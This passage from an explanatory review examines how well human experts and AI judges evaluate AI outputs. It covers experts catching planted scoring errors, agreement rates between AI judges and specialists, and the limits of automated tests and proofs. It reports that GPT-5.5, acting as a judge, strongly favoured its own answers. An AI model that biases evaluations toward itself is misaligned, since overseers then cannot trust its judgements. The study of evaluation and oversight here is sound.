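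If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. The researchers kept only errors that someone could verify by watching the video, so errors requiring outside knowledge might be harder to catch.

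The planted scores had little effect on the experts' own. The experts revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong score. Scoring the videos before seeing the AI's assessment may have protected them. A developer could easily do the same by asking raters to commit to a choice before showing them a critique.

The AI also found a mistake that all 12 experts had missed. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA replication in prophase I, but it happens earlier. One expert had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge this. Teaching experience was evidently a poor proxy for expertise in cell biology, and the AI supplied knowledge that the group didn't have.

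The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's genuine scores. But this error was measured against the scores of one researcher who had read the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the reference came from the experts' original scores. No comparison group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from scoring them a second time.

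### AI judges compared with subject experts

The most drastic change is to replace the human rater with a model. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of answers in their own fields, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with each other. It agreed with lay people 80% of the time in both fields. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points, equivalent to one of the 25 questions used for each field.

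The written explanations help show why. Experts objected to outdated or potentially harmful advice, such as giving a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the prompt. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that the detail could overwhelm a client.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but results with newer judges are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared how an AI judge and two experts assessed AI agents' experiment planning, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared how GPT-5.5 and experts assessed AI-written research reports.

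| Material | AI judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Dietetics answers (GPT-4) | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health answers (GPT-4) | 60% | 72% |
| Experiment plans | correlations of 0.41 and 0.54 | correlation of 0.73 |
| Research reports (GPT-5.5) | 68% | 58% |

The margins of error overlap for the experiment plans, and the result for research reports rests on only ten pairs. In the study of empathic conversations, too, the best language model matched experts about as well as the experts matched each other. So AI judges sometimes do as well as an individual expert, at least where experts often disagree.

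A larger test in medicine was less favourable. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers that four AI systems gave to questions in the physicians' own specialties. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. Averaged over five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, Gemini put two systems in the same order as the physicians 73% of the time, Claude 63% and GPT-5.5 40%. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last.

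With only four systems to rank, a few close results could change these percentages a lot. The physicians' ranking is also a reasonable but imperfect standard. OpenEvidence, the company behind the winning system, supplied the questions and ran the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. However, the physicians didn't know which system had written each answer, and those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, though by a smaller margin.

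### Who checks the AI judge

Feng and colleagues also combined the three AI judges into a jury, which ranked pairs of systems in the same order as the physicians only 47% of the time, less often than Gemini or Claude alone. AI judges can share errors, as people can, so a developer can't confirm that one is right by comparing it with another. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), OLMo 2 32B compared replies written to counter the same hate speech post. Its average agreement (κ) was 0.39 with 11 other models but only 0.11 with experts. Gehrmann found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time on whether a source article supported a summary, more often than human raters did, but both were less accurate than a smaller model trained for that task.

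AI judges can also be consistent but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges and found two that nearly always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position on the page. Answer length had almost no effect on any of the 21, which suggests that developers have reduced at least one familiar bias.

When few outputs are flawed, an AI judge can agree with people on most of them and still miss every flaw. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the researchers about whether a description was faithful in 102 of 105 responses. It called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies. Its κ would be zero, the same as for a program that always answers yes. Three flawed responses are also too few to measure how often a judge misses flaws, since a judge that catches half of all flaws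 would miss all three one time in eight.

An AI judge therefore needs the same kind of test as a human rater, and someone has to verify the test's answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared candidate judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, but couldn't determine whether any was correct and concluded that a human expert was needed. The paper adds that the expert may be wrong too. A developer who uses an AI judge needs far fewer expert judgements than one who relies on experts for every label, but mistakes in those judgements matter more because the judgements determine which AI judge the developer trusts.

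### Tests and proofs

Some outputs don't need a judge of either kind. A computer can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. The checker would reject the division by zero in the false proof that 2 = 1, even if a rater couldn't find it. Such checks are a good argument against the claim that training always needs people who can see the flaw.

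AI judges also do better when there is a right answer. The best judge Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 96% of items labelled for objective correctness, including mathematics and coding problems, while GPT-4o, from 2024, was right on 67%. On a set of human preferences, no judge agreed with the human choice much more than 85% of the time, although disagreement among the people may have limited that figure.

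However, a check covers only what someone built into it. In the earlier experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person may still need to confirm that the statement matches what the user asked for. That takes some expertise, though usually much less than checking a thirty-page proof line by line.

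In other fields, the easiest outcome to check is a poor measure of quality. Anyone can look up who won a court case, but Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are unfavourable, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side.

The confidence interval example falls somewhere between a proof and a legal brief in how much of it a program can check. A program could draw 10,000 samples from a population with a known average, build a 95% interval from each, and confirm that about 9,500 of them contain that average. This would support the plain answer without asking a rater to choose. But someone who believed the fluent answer could take the same result as confirmation, because they expected 95% too. Someone who understands the difference between the two answers would still have to explain what the simulation had tested.
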